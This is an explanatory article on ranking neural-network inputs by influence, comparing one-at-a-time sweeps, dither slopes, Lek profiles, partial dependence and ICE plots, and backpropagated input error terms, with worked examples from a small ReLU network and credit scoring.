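# Sensitivity analysis for neural networks: ranking inputs by varying them one at a time and by backpropagated error

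## What it means for an input to influence a neural network

Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. For a neural network, the result is usually a ranking of the inputs by how much they affect the output. A lender may want such a ranking to tell applicants why their loan was denied, and an engineer may want one to find out which sensors a machine could do without. Inspecting the network's parameters seldom reveals the ranking, because each input's effect depends on many parameters at once.

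*Data Mining with Neural Networks* (Bigus, 1996), a book for executives and information professionals, describes two ways to rank a network's inputs by influence. In one, the analyst changes a single input while holding the others fixed and records the output. In the other, the analyst propagates the error signals from training back to the inputs and adds them up. Both methods are easy to carry out, but interpreting the resulting numbers is harder and requires a rough understanding of what a network computes and how training works.

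### What a feedforward network computes

A feedforward network turns a list of numbers, the inputs, into an output by a fixed sequence of simple sums. Between the inputs and the output lie one or more layers of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a function, the activation function, to the total. With inputs x1 to xn, the value of hidden unit j is

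h_j = φ(w_j1·x1 + w_j2·x2 + … + w_jn·xn + b_j)

where the w's are the weights, b_j is the bias and φ is the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden values plus a bias of its own, sometimes with another activation function on top. A network with several hidden layers repeats the step, each layer taking the previous layer's values as its inputs.

*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026), a primer for school-leavers, works through two common activation functions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Because these functions bend, an input can have a strong effect at some input values and none at others. If φ left every number unchanged, the whole network would reduce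 to one weighted sum, each input's effect would be the same everywhere, and there would be little to analyse. Networks have grown much larger since 1996, but Donner and colleagues point out that current frontier models still rest on the same core ideas.

A network small enough to follow by hand will serve as the example network. It has three inputs, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units with ReLU activation, and the output

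y = 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·max(0, x3)

The first hidden unit has weight 1 on x1 and x2, weight 0 on x3, and bias −1. The second has weight 1 on x3, weight 0 on the other two, and no bias. The output weights are 2 and 0.5, respectively. So x1 and x2 affect the output only when their sum is above 1, while x3 always adds half its own value.

When x1 = x2 = 0.4 and x3 = 0.5, the output is 0.25, all of it due to x3, and a small change to x1 has no effect. When x1 and x2 are both raised to 0.9, the output is 1.85, and raising x1 by another 0.1 adds 0.2. The effect of x1 depends on the value of x2, which is called an interaction. Whether x1 matters more than x3 in this network therefore depends on the input values and the size of the change.

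### Error, derivatives and backpropagation

In practice nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training sets them, using cases for which the right answer, the target t, is already on record. The network's output minus the target is the residual for that case. An error function then condenses all the residuals into the single number that training reduces. A common choice is half the squared residual, summed over cases:

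E = ½ Σ (y − t)²

Some authors, Donner and colleagues among them, average the squares instead, which changes only the scale.

Reducing E requires derivatives, which are the rates at which one quantity changes with another while everything else stays fixed. In the example network, the derivative of the output with respect to x3 is 0.5 for any x3 above zero. The derivative with respect to x1 is 2 where x1 + x2 is greater than 1, and 0 where the sum is less than 1. Training by gradient descent computes the derivative of E with respect to every weight and bias, moves each of them a small step in the direction that lowers E, and repeats.

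Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass, working from the output back towards the inputs. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the error at a layer as the weighted sum of the next layer's errors, times the derivative of the activation function at that layer. If the case with x1 = x2 = 0.9 and x3 = 0.5 has the target 1.65, the output of 1.85 leaves a residual of 0.2. The first hidden unit feeds the output through a weight of 2, and its ReLU has slope 1 here, so its error is 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4. The second hidden unit's error is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. The derivative of E with respect to a weight is the error of the unit it feeds, times the value arriving along that weight. For the weight from x1 to the first hidden unit, this is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is positive, so a slightly smaller weight would reduce E.

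Ordinary training stops at this point because the inputs are data, which training does not adjust. Carrying the same multiplication one step further gives the derivative of the error with respect to the inputs. In the university lecture *Interpretability*, Zemel points out that the computation used for training also yields this derivative, which contains the model's sensitivity to changes in its input. Bigus's second procedure takes this extra step.

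### Four questions in one

"Which input matters most?" sounds like one question. It is at least four, and a credit application is enough to pull them apart.

In *Neural Nets Tell Why*, Klimasauskas imagines a network that scores applicants on income, expenses, number of credit cards, whether they rent or own their home, and so on. A score below 0.5 means refusal, and one applicant has scored 0.30. The score would rise to 0.60 with ten per cent more income, to 0.40 with ten per cent less in expenses, and to 0.31 if the applicant owned a home instead of renting. Income has the largest effect for this applicant, so Klimasauskas gives low income as the main reason for the refusal. But ten per cent less income lowers the score by 0.15, only half of what ten per cent more adds. He also warns that the figures hold for this applicant alone, and that renting or owning might be the most important factor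 for another.

Klimasauskas's table covers small changes, but one can extend the illustration by varying each input over its whole range, from the lowest value in the lender's files to the highest. Suppose the score levels off soon after the ten per cent rise in income, so that income can move it only between 0.10 and 0.65. Suppose also that expenses have a more gradual effect that doesn't level off, so that the score falls from 0.90 at the lowest expenses to 0.02 at the highest. Expenses now rank first, for the same applicant and the same network.

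On a third reading, an input's influence is how much worse or better the network's predictions would be if that input were changed. Unlike the first two readings, this one depends on whether past borrowers repaid. If nearly everyone in the files has expenses within a narrow band, the wide swing in the score rarely occurs, and a lender who made the expenses figure less precise would lose little accuracy. Renting or owning barely changed the score of the applicant at 0.30, but among the many applicants near the border it may separate those who repaid from those who did not, so it could rank first on this reading. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies networks to a problem in topology, gives the same caution in general terms, that a network may respond steeply to a feature that is not critical for its overall accuracy.

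One can measure an input's effect on the error E by changing the input slightly in the trained network, or by removing it and training a new network without it. In the second case, other inputs may compensate for the missing one. Either measurement can cover a single prediction or all of them. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) sorts explanation methods along these lines, by whether they measure the sensitivity of the output or the predictive value of the input, and by whether they explain one case or the model's overall behaviour. It criticizes earlier methods for single cases because they all relied on sensitivity.

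On the last reading, an input has influence if changing the applicant's actual circumstances would make the loan safer. The score can mislead badly here. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts, which raises their score but not their ability to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, likewise distinguish actions that reverse a model's decision from actions that improve the underlying situation. Home ownership, which ranked first on the third reading, might rank last on this one. If owners repay more reliably only because people with steady earnings tend to buy homes, then a tenant who buys a home does not become a better borrower, and the mortgage may make them a worse one.

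One might hope that these are four rough measurements of a single thing, which would converge with enough data. They would not. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, approach the matter by asking what it would take for an input to be irrelevant, and they define irrelevance separately for the function, for prediction and for cause:

- At a single point, an input is irrelevant to the function if the derivative there is zero. It is irrelevant globally if no change in it, from any starting point, alters the output. Global irrelevance implies a zero derivative everywhere, but a zero derivative at one point implies very little. In the example network x1 has a zero derivative at x1 = x2 = 0.4 and is plainly not irrelevant.
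- For prediction, they compare the lowest expected error that a given class of models can reach with the input and without it. The input is irrelevant if the two are equal.
- For cause, the input is irrelevant if setting it to a different value by intervention would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged.

In one of their simple counterexamples, two inputs are always equal and the output is their average. The function depends on both, yet either can be removed without losing accuracy if the model is flexible enough to use the other instead. In another, X affects Y only through M. Once M is among the inputs, X adds nothing to the prediction, although changing X would still change Y. More data cannot remove these differences, because the definitions concern whole populations rather than samples. Raskutti and colleagues give conditions under which some of the definitions agree. These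 include inputs that do not duplicate one another and, for the causal definition, values assigned at random, but a lender's files are unlikely to meet either condition.

### What Bigus wanted the ranking for

In the chapter *Analyzing Neural Networks for Decision Support*, Bigus (1996) distinguished between using a neural network to make decisions and using one to help a person make them. If a lender uses a network to process loan applications, he wrote, what matters is that it makes money and avoids losses, so accuracy is enough. In decision support, the person deciding wants to know which factors are key in telling good risks from bad. In one of his examples, a company has modelled customer satisfaction and must decide whether to spend a fixed sum on a new waiting room or on another technician, who would cut the average wait by ten minutes.

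The first procedure he described is to vary one input from its minimum to its maximum while holding the others at a fixed value, such as their mean or median, and note how far the output moves. Repeating this for each input gives the ranking. He recommended the second procedure as more automated. Backpropagation already computes error terms, so one can carry them back to the input layer, accumulate them over time and normalise the totals into relative contributions. He reasoned that "the input with the largest error has the largest impact on the output", and concluded that the totals show how sensitive the function is to changes in each input.

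Bigus presented these as two ways to get the same ranking, but they measure different things. The first procedure measures how the output changes as one input varies over its whole range while the others stay at one chosen setting. The second uses the derivative of the error, which depends on the targets as well as the network, so an input's total depends partly on how wrong the network was. Neither procedure measures what customers would do if the company changed something, which is what its choice between a waiting room and a technician depends on.

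## Changing one input while the others stay fixed

A one-at-a-time sweep, the first procedure in Bigus's chapter, requires only a trained network and the freedom to run it on made-up inputs. The analyst needs neither the weights nor the right answers, so the same steps work for any model that turns inputs into an output:

1. Choose a reference point, meaning the values at which the other inputs will stay. These may be their means, their medians or the values of one actual case.
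2. Choose how to move the input under study, either through its whole range or by a small step up and down.
3. Run the network at each setting and record the output.
4. Put the input back to its reference value and repeat with the next one.
5. Reduce each input's outputs to a single score, and rank the inputs by the size of the score.

One common score is the range of the output over a full sweep:

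range = largest output in the sweep − smallest output in the sweep

Another is the two-sided slope, which takes only two runs:

slope = [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

Here x is the input's reference value, h is a small step, and f is the output with every other input held at its reference value. As h shrinks, the slope approaches the derivative of the output with respect to that input, called the output derivative below. Its sign shows whether raising the input raises or lowers the output. To rank the inputs, the analyst compares absolute values.

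If the output follows a straight line, the range is the size of the slope times the width of the sweep. Trained networks often produce other shapes. In *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, Lek, Belaud and colleagues (1996) trained a network to predict trout density in Pyrenean streams from eight habitat measurements, then swept each input in turn. Predicted density was highest at elevations between 600 and 1,000 metres, fell steeply up to 1,300 metres, and hardly changed from there to 1,900. Elevation was the most influential input, and the range over a full sweep reflects this, but a two-sided slope at 1,500 metres or at the peak would be close to zero.

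A sweep that tests too few values can also miss an input's effect when the output curve returns to where it began. In the same network, predicted density was lowest at a surface velocity of about 90 centimetres per second and higher in both slower and faster water. Running the network only at the lowest and highest velocities would show little difference in predicted density. Testing enough values in between includes the dip in the range, but the sweep still misses any peak that lies entirely between two tested values.

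Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 1 when an input passes some value. The range is 1, as it would be for a steady climb, so it does not show that most changes to the input have no effect. The two-sided slope is zero unless the two runs fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If they do, the slope is 1/(2h), where h is the step, so its size depends more on the analyst's choice of step than on the network. A step of 0.01 gives a slope of 50, and a step of 0.1 gives 5.

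### Small steps: Klimasauskas's dither

Klimasauskas, the founder of the neural-network software company NeuralWare, published his small-step procedure in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in 1991, with a complete C program. He calls the small step the "dither". The program adds the dither to one input, runs the network, subtracts the dither from the original value, and runs the network again. For a network with N inputs and M outputs, this gives an M × N table of slopes, one for each output-input pair.

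The program computes a slope in each direction and averages the two:

½ · [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h + ½ · [f(x) − f(x − h)] / h = [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

Averaging the slopes for an increase and a decrease cancels the unchanged output f(x) and leaves the two-sided slope. It also hides any difference between the two directions. For the credit applicant at 0.30, raising income by 1 per cent adds 0.03 to the score, but lowering it by 1 per cent subtracts only 0.015, so the average slope is 0.0225. Raising expenses by 10 per cent lowers the score by 0.05, while cutting them by 10 per cent adds 0.10, so the average slope is −0.0075. By these averages, income has three times the effect of expenses. But an applicant who wants to reach the pass mark of 0.5 should use the upward slope for income. If the score changes linearly, that slope implies a raise of about 7 per cent, whereas the average implies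 about 9. Klimasauskas suggests reporting the two directions separately as a possible change to the program.

Klimasauskas demonstrated the method on a problem he built, whose answer he knew. The network had three inputs between 0 and 1, five hidden units and two outputs, the second being the opposite of the first. In the 36 training cases, the first output should be 1 when input 2 is between 0.3 and 0.7, or when input 2 is above 0.7 and input 1 is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Input 3 was noise. After training, he computed the slopes on a grid of values for inputs 1 and 2, with input 3 fixed at 0.5 and a dither of 0.01.

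The slopes were large only near the borders between outputs of 0 and 1. The output responded most to input 1 when that input was between 0.45 and 0.55 and input 2 was above 0.7. It responded most to input 2 when that input was between 0.25 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 0.8. Away from the borders, the output had levelled off at 0 or 1 (saturation), so small changes to the inputs had little effect. For a lender, the method therefore works best on applicants close to the border between approval and rejection. When the network firmly rejects an applicant, every slope may be near zero, and ranking the inputs by such small slopes means little.

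Klimasauskas's remedy is to enlarge the dither until the output changes noticeably. In the previous section's example network, y = 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·max(0, x3), any dither up to 0.2 gives x1 a slope of zero when x1 = x2 = 0.4. A dither of 0.3 moves x1 between 0.1 and 0.7 and gives a slope of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. The network's true slopes for x1 are 0 and 2, so 0.33 matches neither, but it shows that x1 can affect the output near this case. Klimasauskas adds that the size of the dither needed helps in judging a conclusion, because one that a tiny change can overturn deserves less confidence.

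He also noticed that, at a border, the output responded somewhat to all the inputs, even though only one should have mattered there. He explained that a network of this kind builds its output by fitting smooth humps together, which leaves the borders lumpy. With the weights he printed, his formula gives slopes of about −3, 31 and −0.7 at input 1 = 0.5, input 2 = 0.25 and input 3 = 0.5, a point on the lower border. Input 2 rightly has the steepest slope, but the slope for input 3, the noise input, isn't zero. At input 1 = 0.2 and input 2 = 0.9, well inside a region, even input 1 has a slope of less than 0.001. A useless input can therefore have a steeper slope in a case near a border than a useful input has in a case far from one, which makes slopes from different cases hard to compare.

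To illustrate his warning that the results hold only for the current set of inputs, he estimated his own willingness to buy a software package on a scale from 0 to 1. At $500, a ten per cent price increase lowered it by 0.05 if he merely wanted to learn about neural networks, but raised it by 0.10 if he had a particular application in mind, because in his experience good tools cost money. His purpose therefore changed both the direction and the size of the price's effect.

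### Full sweeps and the choice of reference point

Bigus's sweep from minimum to maximum avoids the worst of the saturation problem because it covers the steep parts of a curve as well as the flat ones. Bigus concludes that the input is certainly important if the output changes considerably, and not very important if nothing happens. A large change does show that the network's output depends on the input, but a lack of change shows only that the input has no effect while the others are at that reference point.

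The table shows the difference for the example network. It gives the range of the output as each input goes from 0 to 1 while the other two stay fixed at the value in the left column.

| Other inputs fixed at | Range for x1 | Range for x2 | Range for x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

x3 is the only input that has any effect when the others are fixed at 0, but it ranks last when they are fixed at 0.5 or 1. The order changes at 0.25, where all three ranges are 0.5. The network is the same in every row, and no row is more correct than another.

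Bigus suggests fixing the other inputs at their mean or median, which is a reasonable default because it keeps the sweep near the middle of the data. But the means may not describe any real case. If a lender records renting as 0 and owning as 1, and 40 per cent of applicants own, the mean is 0.4, a value no applicant has. The median is 0, so the reference applicant is a renter and the sweep shows nothing about owners.

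A slope measured at the middle can also be misleading. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the example network is at its bend, where lowering x1 has no effect and raising it changes the output with a slope of 2. The two-sided slope is 1, but the output never changes with x1 at that rate.

The choice of where to fix the other inputs is arbitrary, so Lek and colleagues repeated the sweep at five settings. Their network had eight inputs, eight hidden units and one output, and they trained it on measurements from 232 stretches of 13 streams, where they had sampled about 12,000 trout. For each input, they chose 12 evenly spaced values between its recorded minimum and maximum. They ran the network on all 12 values with the other seven inputs all set to their minimums, then repeated this with those inputs at their first quartiles, medians, third quartiles and maximums. This gave five outputs for each value. They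 took the median of the five and drew a curve through the 12 medians. Other researchers call this the Lek profile method.

Taking the median makes the curve less dependent on any one reference point, but it discards the evidence of interaction from the five sweeps. Suppose the inputs of the example network are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so that the other inputs are held at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in turn. The output's range as x1 varies is then 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the five sweeps. At every value of x1, the median output is the one from the middle sweep, so the final profile is identical to a single sweep at 0.5 and doesn't show the range growing from 0 to 2.

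R-bloggers' *Sensitivity analysis for neural networks* describes a later version of the method for the statistical language R. The program holds the other inputs at their minimum, their 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles and their maximum, and draws a separate line for each level. Parallel lines mean that the other inputs shift the output up or down without changing the effect of the input under study, while lines that fan out or cross mean there is an interaction. In the example network, the lines for x1 would fan out and those for x3 would be parallel. The plot would not show whether x2 or x3 caused the fanning, because both increase together from one line to the next.

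Moving the other inputs together also creates combinations that may not exist. Lek and colleagues asked whether the method should exclude situations that never occur in nature and were absent from the training data. For example, one of their eight inputs was the Froude number, which is the water's mean velocity divided by the square root of depth times gravity. Increasing the depth while holding the velocities and the Froude number fixed describes a stream that hardly makes physical sense. They could judge the method only by whether its curves agreed with the findings of field studies, and most did. For instance, predicted density rose with the share of sheltered area up to about 2 per cent and then levelled off, as an earlier statistical analysis had found.

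Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, describe a modification that sorts the training cases into clusters and holds the other inputs at the centre of each cluster. These reference points are more realistic and make unlikely combinations rarer, but the result depends on how the clustering was done. The original form has stayed in use. In the 2023 study *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)*, researchers computed Lek profiles for a network that related the activity of five genes in single cells to patients' prognosis.

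### Averages over the data, and a curve for each case

Instead of choosing a few reference points, an analyst can use every case in the data. For one value v of the input under study, the analyst puts v into every case, leaves each case's other inputs as they are, runs the network on all of them, and averages the outputs:

average(v) = [f(v, rest of case 1) + … + f(v, rest of case J)] / J

where J is the number of cases. Repeating this for a series of values gives a curve, the partial dependence plot, which comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*. It differs from a sweep at the mean. The sweep averages the other inputs first and then runs the network once, while partial dependence runs the network on every case and averages the outputs. When the function bends, the two can differ.

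In the example network, the partial dependence on x1 differs from the sweep. With the inputs independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the partial dependence at x1 = v is v² + 0.25, a smooth curve that steepens as x1 increases. The sweep, with the other inputs held at their mean of 0.5, stays at 0.25 until x1 reaches 0.5 and then rises in a straight line. Both go from 0.25 to 1.25, so the range is 1 either way. But in many cases x1 affects the output below 0.5, which an analyst looking only at the sweep would miss. When x2 is 0.9, for example, the output starts to rise once x1 passes 0.1.

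Averaging has a weakness of its own, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, demonstrate with simulated data. They drew 1,000 cases in which the outcome was

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·(1 if X3 ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise

with all three inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. When X3 is negative, Y falls by 5 for each unit of X2. When X3 is zero or more, Y rises by 5. They fitted a model made of decision trees to the data and drew its partial dependence on X2. Because the rising and falling cases were about equally common, they cancelled, and the curve was nearly flat. By this plot the input with the strongest effect in the whole formula appeared to have none.

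Goldstein and colleagues instead draw a separate curve for each case before averaging, in what they call an individual conditional expectation plot. Each curve is a one-at-a-time sweep with an actual case as its reference point, and the average of all the curves is the partial dependence curve. For the simulated data, one set of curves rises and another falls. Two variants of the plot make such differences easier to see. The first subtracts from each curve its value at a common starting point, so that all the curves begin at zero and show only the effect of the input. The second plots the slope of each curve. If there is no interaction, the slope curves coincide. If there is one, the standard deviation of the slopes shows at which values of the input it occurs.

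The cancellation also appeared in real data on Boston house prices. The average curve of predicted price against the age of the homes in an area was largely flat, with perhaps a slight decline. In the separate curves, predicted prices rose with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median and fell where they had fewer. The cumulative differences reached about 14 per cent of the range of prices.

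An analyst can still rank inputs from the curves for single cases by scoring each curve and averaging the scores. In the example network, the curve for x1 has a range of twice the case's x2 value, while the curve for x3 always has a range of 0.5. Over evenly spread data the average ranges are 1 and 0.5, so x1 ranks above x3. This order holds only for the three-quarters of cases in which x2 is above 0.25.

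*Reduction of Computation Complexity of Neural Network Sensitivity Analysis* (Zhao, Hamilton and Story, 2016), a patent belonging to the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, describes changing one input at a time in every record, by 20 per cent or by one standard deviation, and noting how the score changes. It gives variance as an example of how to summarise those changes. If that means variance around the average change, an input with a large effect can rank last. In the example network, raising x3 by a fixed amount adds the same quantity to the output in every case, so the variance is zero however large that quantity is. Averaging the absolute changes, or their squares, avoids this.

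Some analysts record the network's error instead of its output. In one such method, which Pizarroso and colleagues call input perturbation, the analyst adds random noise to one input and measures how much the error changes. *FFINO* (2025) applied this kind of test to two networks that predict the flow of hydrogen in underground storage, and found that only the maximum relative permeability of water had even a moderate effect on the accuracy of pressure predictions. This test requires known correct outputs, and it measures how much an input contributes to accuracy, whereas an ordinary sweep measures how much the output changes with the input.

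### The cost in network runs

A full sweep at one reference point takes N × K runs, where N is the number of inputs and K the number of values for each. Lek and colleagues used eight inputs, 12 values and five settings of the other inputs, which took 480 runs. The R program would take 4,800 for the same eight inputs with its defaults of 100 values and six settings. Klimasauskas's program takes two runs per input plus one for the unchanged case, so seven for his three inputs. A modern computer handles these numbers easily, but repeating the procedure for every case multiplies the total by the number of cases, J, and the computing time can then become a serious problem.

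Zhao and colleagues give an example with more than a thousand inputs and about two million records, which requires over two billion runs even with a single step per input. Each run is also slow, because every hidden unit multiplies all the inputs by their weights. The total work therefore grows with the square of the number of inputs. In this example, the analysis took about half a day.

Most of that arithmetic is repetition, because only one input differs between one run and the next. Zhao and colleagues save the weighted sum in each hidden unit from the unchanged record. Call this sum a_j for hidden unit j. If input k changes by Δ, the new sum is

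a_j + w_jk · Δ

which takes one multiplication in place of a thousand. In the example network with x1 = x2 = 0.9 and x3 = 0.5, the stored sums are 0.8 and 0.5. Raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.1 × 1 to the first and 0.1 × 0 to the second. The new output is 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.05, the same as a full run would give.

With this shortcut, the work grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the analysis took about two hours, roughly six times faster than before. This is far less than the thousandfold saving in the first layer's multiplications, presumably because the activation functions and the rest of the program take as long as before. The shortcut applies only to the first hidden layer. All the hidden values may have changed after the activation function, so any further layers must be computed in full. The shortcut therefore suits the wide, shallow networks that Zhao and colleagues had in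 mind, which usually had one hidden layer and seldom more than a hundred hidden units. It saves much less in a deep network.

### Percentages, raw units and standard deviations

Two analysts can run the same network at the same reference point and still rank the inputs differently if they define an equal step differently. Suppose a lender's score rises linearly by 0.004 for every $1,000 of income and by 0.03 for every year in the current job, with no interaction between the two. An applicant earns $50,000 and has been in the job for two years. Among all applicants, the standard deviation is $20,000 for income and four years for time in the job.

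- With steps of ten per cent, $5,000 more income adds 0.02 and another 0.2 years in the job adds 0.006. Income ranks first.
- With steps of one standard deviation, income adds 0.08 and time in the job adds 0.12. Time in the job ranks first.
- With steps of one raw unit, the answer depends on the unit. A year in the job counts for more than $1,000 but for less than $10,000, which adds 0.04.

With percentage steps, the ranking can also change from one applicant to the next, even when each input has the same effect per unit for everyone. For someone with the same income and ten years in the job, ten per cent is one year, which adds 0.03 and puts time in the job first. For someone who started this week, the step is zero, so time in the job seems to have no effect. Percentage steps also make no sense for an input that has only two values, such as renting or owning.

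Developers usually rescale the data before training, so the network's inputs may be in different units from the raw data. Klimasauskas therefore advises varying the raw data, because ten per cent of an applicant's income may be a larger or smaller step once the program has transformed it. Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs before comparing slopes, as otherwise the slopes may reflect only each input's scale. An analyst can follow both recommendations by varying the raw input, then multiplying its slope by its standard deviation to get the effect of a typical difference between cases.

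When an input is swept from its minimum to its maximum, the size of the change depends on the most extreme cases, although the method seems to need no choice of unit. One applicant with an enormous income widens the range for income and may move income to the top of the ranking, even if hardly anyone else's income is close to that. Sweeping between, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles reduces the problem.

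Sensitivity also depends on how the change in output is measured. Klimasauskas defines it in his software example as the percentage change in the output divided by the percentage change in the input. At a price of $200, a 10 per cent increase lowers his willingness to buy from 0.5 to 0.4. He gives the sensitivity as −1, which treats the drop as 10 per cent of the 0-to-1 scale. Measured against the starting value of 0.5, the drop is 20 per cent and the sensitivity is −2, the same as the figure he gives for $150. This choice cannot change the ranking of inputs for a single case, because every input's score is divided by the same output, but it can change which cases look most sensitive.

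The right step depends on what the analyst wants to compare. An applicant comparing the effect of ten per cent more income with that of ten per cent less spending can use percentages. If a lender wants to know which typical differences between applicants move the score most, standard deviations are more suitable.

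## Carrying the error back to the input layer

Bigus's second procedure requires the network's weights and the correct answer for every case, neither of which a sweep needs, but it does not use a reference point or step size. A single backward pass then gives a number for every input at once, which is presumably why Bigus called this approach the more automated of the two.

This saves much computation when there are many inputs. In the credit-scoring example from Zhao and colleagues, about two million forward passes and two million backward passes would replace the two billion forward passes of a one-at-a-time analysis.

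### From the residual to the inputs

The derivation starts with a single training case and a network with one hidden layer and one output. Write a_j for the weighted sum inside hidden unit j, including its bias, v_j for the weight from that unit to the output, and r for the residual y − t. The error for the case is E = ½r². If the output is a plain weighted sum of the hidden values, backpropagation gives hidden unit j the error term

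δ_j = r · v_j · φ′(a_j)

where φ′(a_j) is the slope of the activation function at a_j. This error term is the derivative of E with respect to a_j. To find how to adjust the weight w_ji, training multiplies δ_j by the value of input i, and it needs nothing further from the case.

The extra step multiplies δ_j by the weight instead of the input's value, and adds up the products over all m hidden units:

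e_i = w_1i·δ_1 + w_2i·δ_2 + … + w_mi·δ_m

The result, e_i, is the input error term for input i and equals the derivative of E with respect to x_i. If x_i rises by a small amount Δ, the sum inside hidden unit j rises by w_ji·Δ, which changes E by about δ_j·w_ji·Δ. Adding these changes over the hidden units and dividing by Δ gives e_i.

Every δ_j contains the same residual, so r can come outside the sum:

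e_i = r · [v_1·φ′(a_1)·w_1i + … + v_m·φ′(a_m)·w_mi] = r · ∂y/∂x_i

The bracket is the output derivative, ∂y/∂x_i, so an input error term is the residual times the output derivative. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, Engelbrecht (1999) derives the hidden error terms and the output derivatives separately for networks whose output units are also sigmoids. The same relation holds for these networks because the slope of the output sigmoid appears in both the error terms and the derivatives.

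In the example network, y = 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·max(0, x3), the inputs x1 = 1, x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.2 give an output of 1.7. The target is 1.6, so the residual is 0.1. The first hidden unit's error term is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, and the second's is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. Both x1 and x2 feed the first hidden unit through a weight of 1, so each has an input error term of 0.2. The input x3 feeds only the second unit and has a term of 0.05. As a direct check, raising x1 by 0.001 raises the output to 1.702 and E from 0.005 to 0.005202, a rate of 0.202, which is close to the backpropagated 0.2.

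If the network has several outputs, the input error term is a sum with one product for each:

e_i = r_1·∂y_1/∂x_i + r_2·∂y_2/∂x_i + …

In the network Klimasauskas trained, the second output is almost exactly the opposite of the first. Its residual and slope both have the opposite sign, so the product of residual and slope is the same for both outputs and the input's error term doubles. In other networks the products can cancel. If two outputs are both 0.1 too high and an input moves them with slopes of 2 and −2, the input's error term is zero even though it affects both outputs. To rank inputs for one output alone, an analyst can set the other residuals to zero before the backward pass.

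A deeper network repeats the hidden-layer step until the error reaches the first hidden layer, and the last sum does not change. If an input also feeds the output directly, the sum also includes the direct weight times the output unit's error term.

Klimasauskas's network has direct connections of this kind, and his 1991 program already computes the input error terms, although he ranked inputs by dithering them. For every connection, his training routine multiplies the weight by the receiving unit's error and adds the product to a field called ErrorR in the sending unit, even when that unit is an input. His program subtracts the output from the target, so its terms have the opposite sign from those here. The program can print the inputs' ErrorR values along with the rest of the network, but its sensitivity routine doesn't use them, and the next case resets them to zero. A few more lines of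 C would have accumulated them. Bigus writes in his chapter summary that backpropagation networks can compute the ranking as a by-product of training, which is close to what this code did.

Bigus also mentions a quicker method, which is to draw only the network's large weights and see which inputs have large weights into the hidden layer. In the example network, x1 and x3 both have a weight of 1 into that layer, so they would tie. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, explain why large outgoing weights can mislead. The weights' effects may cancel, the units they feed may be saturated, or those units may have only small weights to the rest of the network. The backward pass accounts for all three problems, because it multiplies each first-layer weight by the slopes and weights beyond it and adds the products with their signs.

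### Adding up the terms

One case gives one set of terms. A ranking for the whole data set requires these steps:

1. Run the network on a case and subtract the target from the output.
2. Carry the residual back to the hidden units and then to the inputs.
3. Add each input's term, or its absolute value or square, to a running total for that input.
4. After the last case, divide each total by the sum of all the totals.

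If S_i is the total for input i, and there are n inputs, the last step is

share_i = S_i / (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_n)

When the totals use absolute values or squares, these are the error shares. They sum to one unless the network fits every case perfectly, which makes every total zero and the shares undefined.

The table shows the terms for four cases in the example network.

| Inputs (x1, x2, x3) | Target | Output | Residual | Term for x1 | Term for x2 | Term for x3 |
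|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 |

In the third case x1 and x2 add up to only 0.5, so the first hidden unit is switched off and passes no error back. The residual of −1.0 reaches only x3, at half its size.

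Bigus wrote that one accumulates the errors and normalises them, but not whether to keep their signs, drop them or square the terms. The three methods give different results for the same four cases:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed total | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Absolute total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Share of absolute total | 28.6% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| Squared total | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.255 |
| Share of squared total | 19.3% | 19.3% | 61.4% |

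The signed total is the rate at which the total error would change if an input rose by the same small amount in every case, as when a sensor starts to read slightly high. For x1 the second and fourth cases cancel, because the output is too high in one and too low in the other. A small constant shift in x1 would therefore leave the total error almost unchanged, but x1 still affects the error in both cases. Signed totals are also awkward to normalise, because totals of 0.3 and −0.2, for example, would give "shares" of 300 and −200 per cent.

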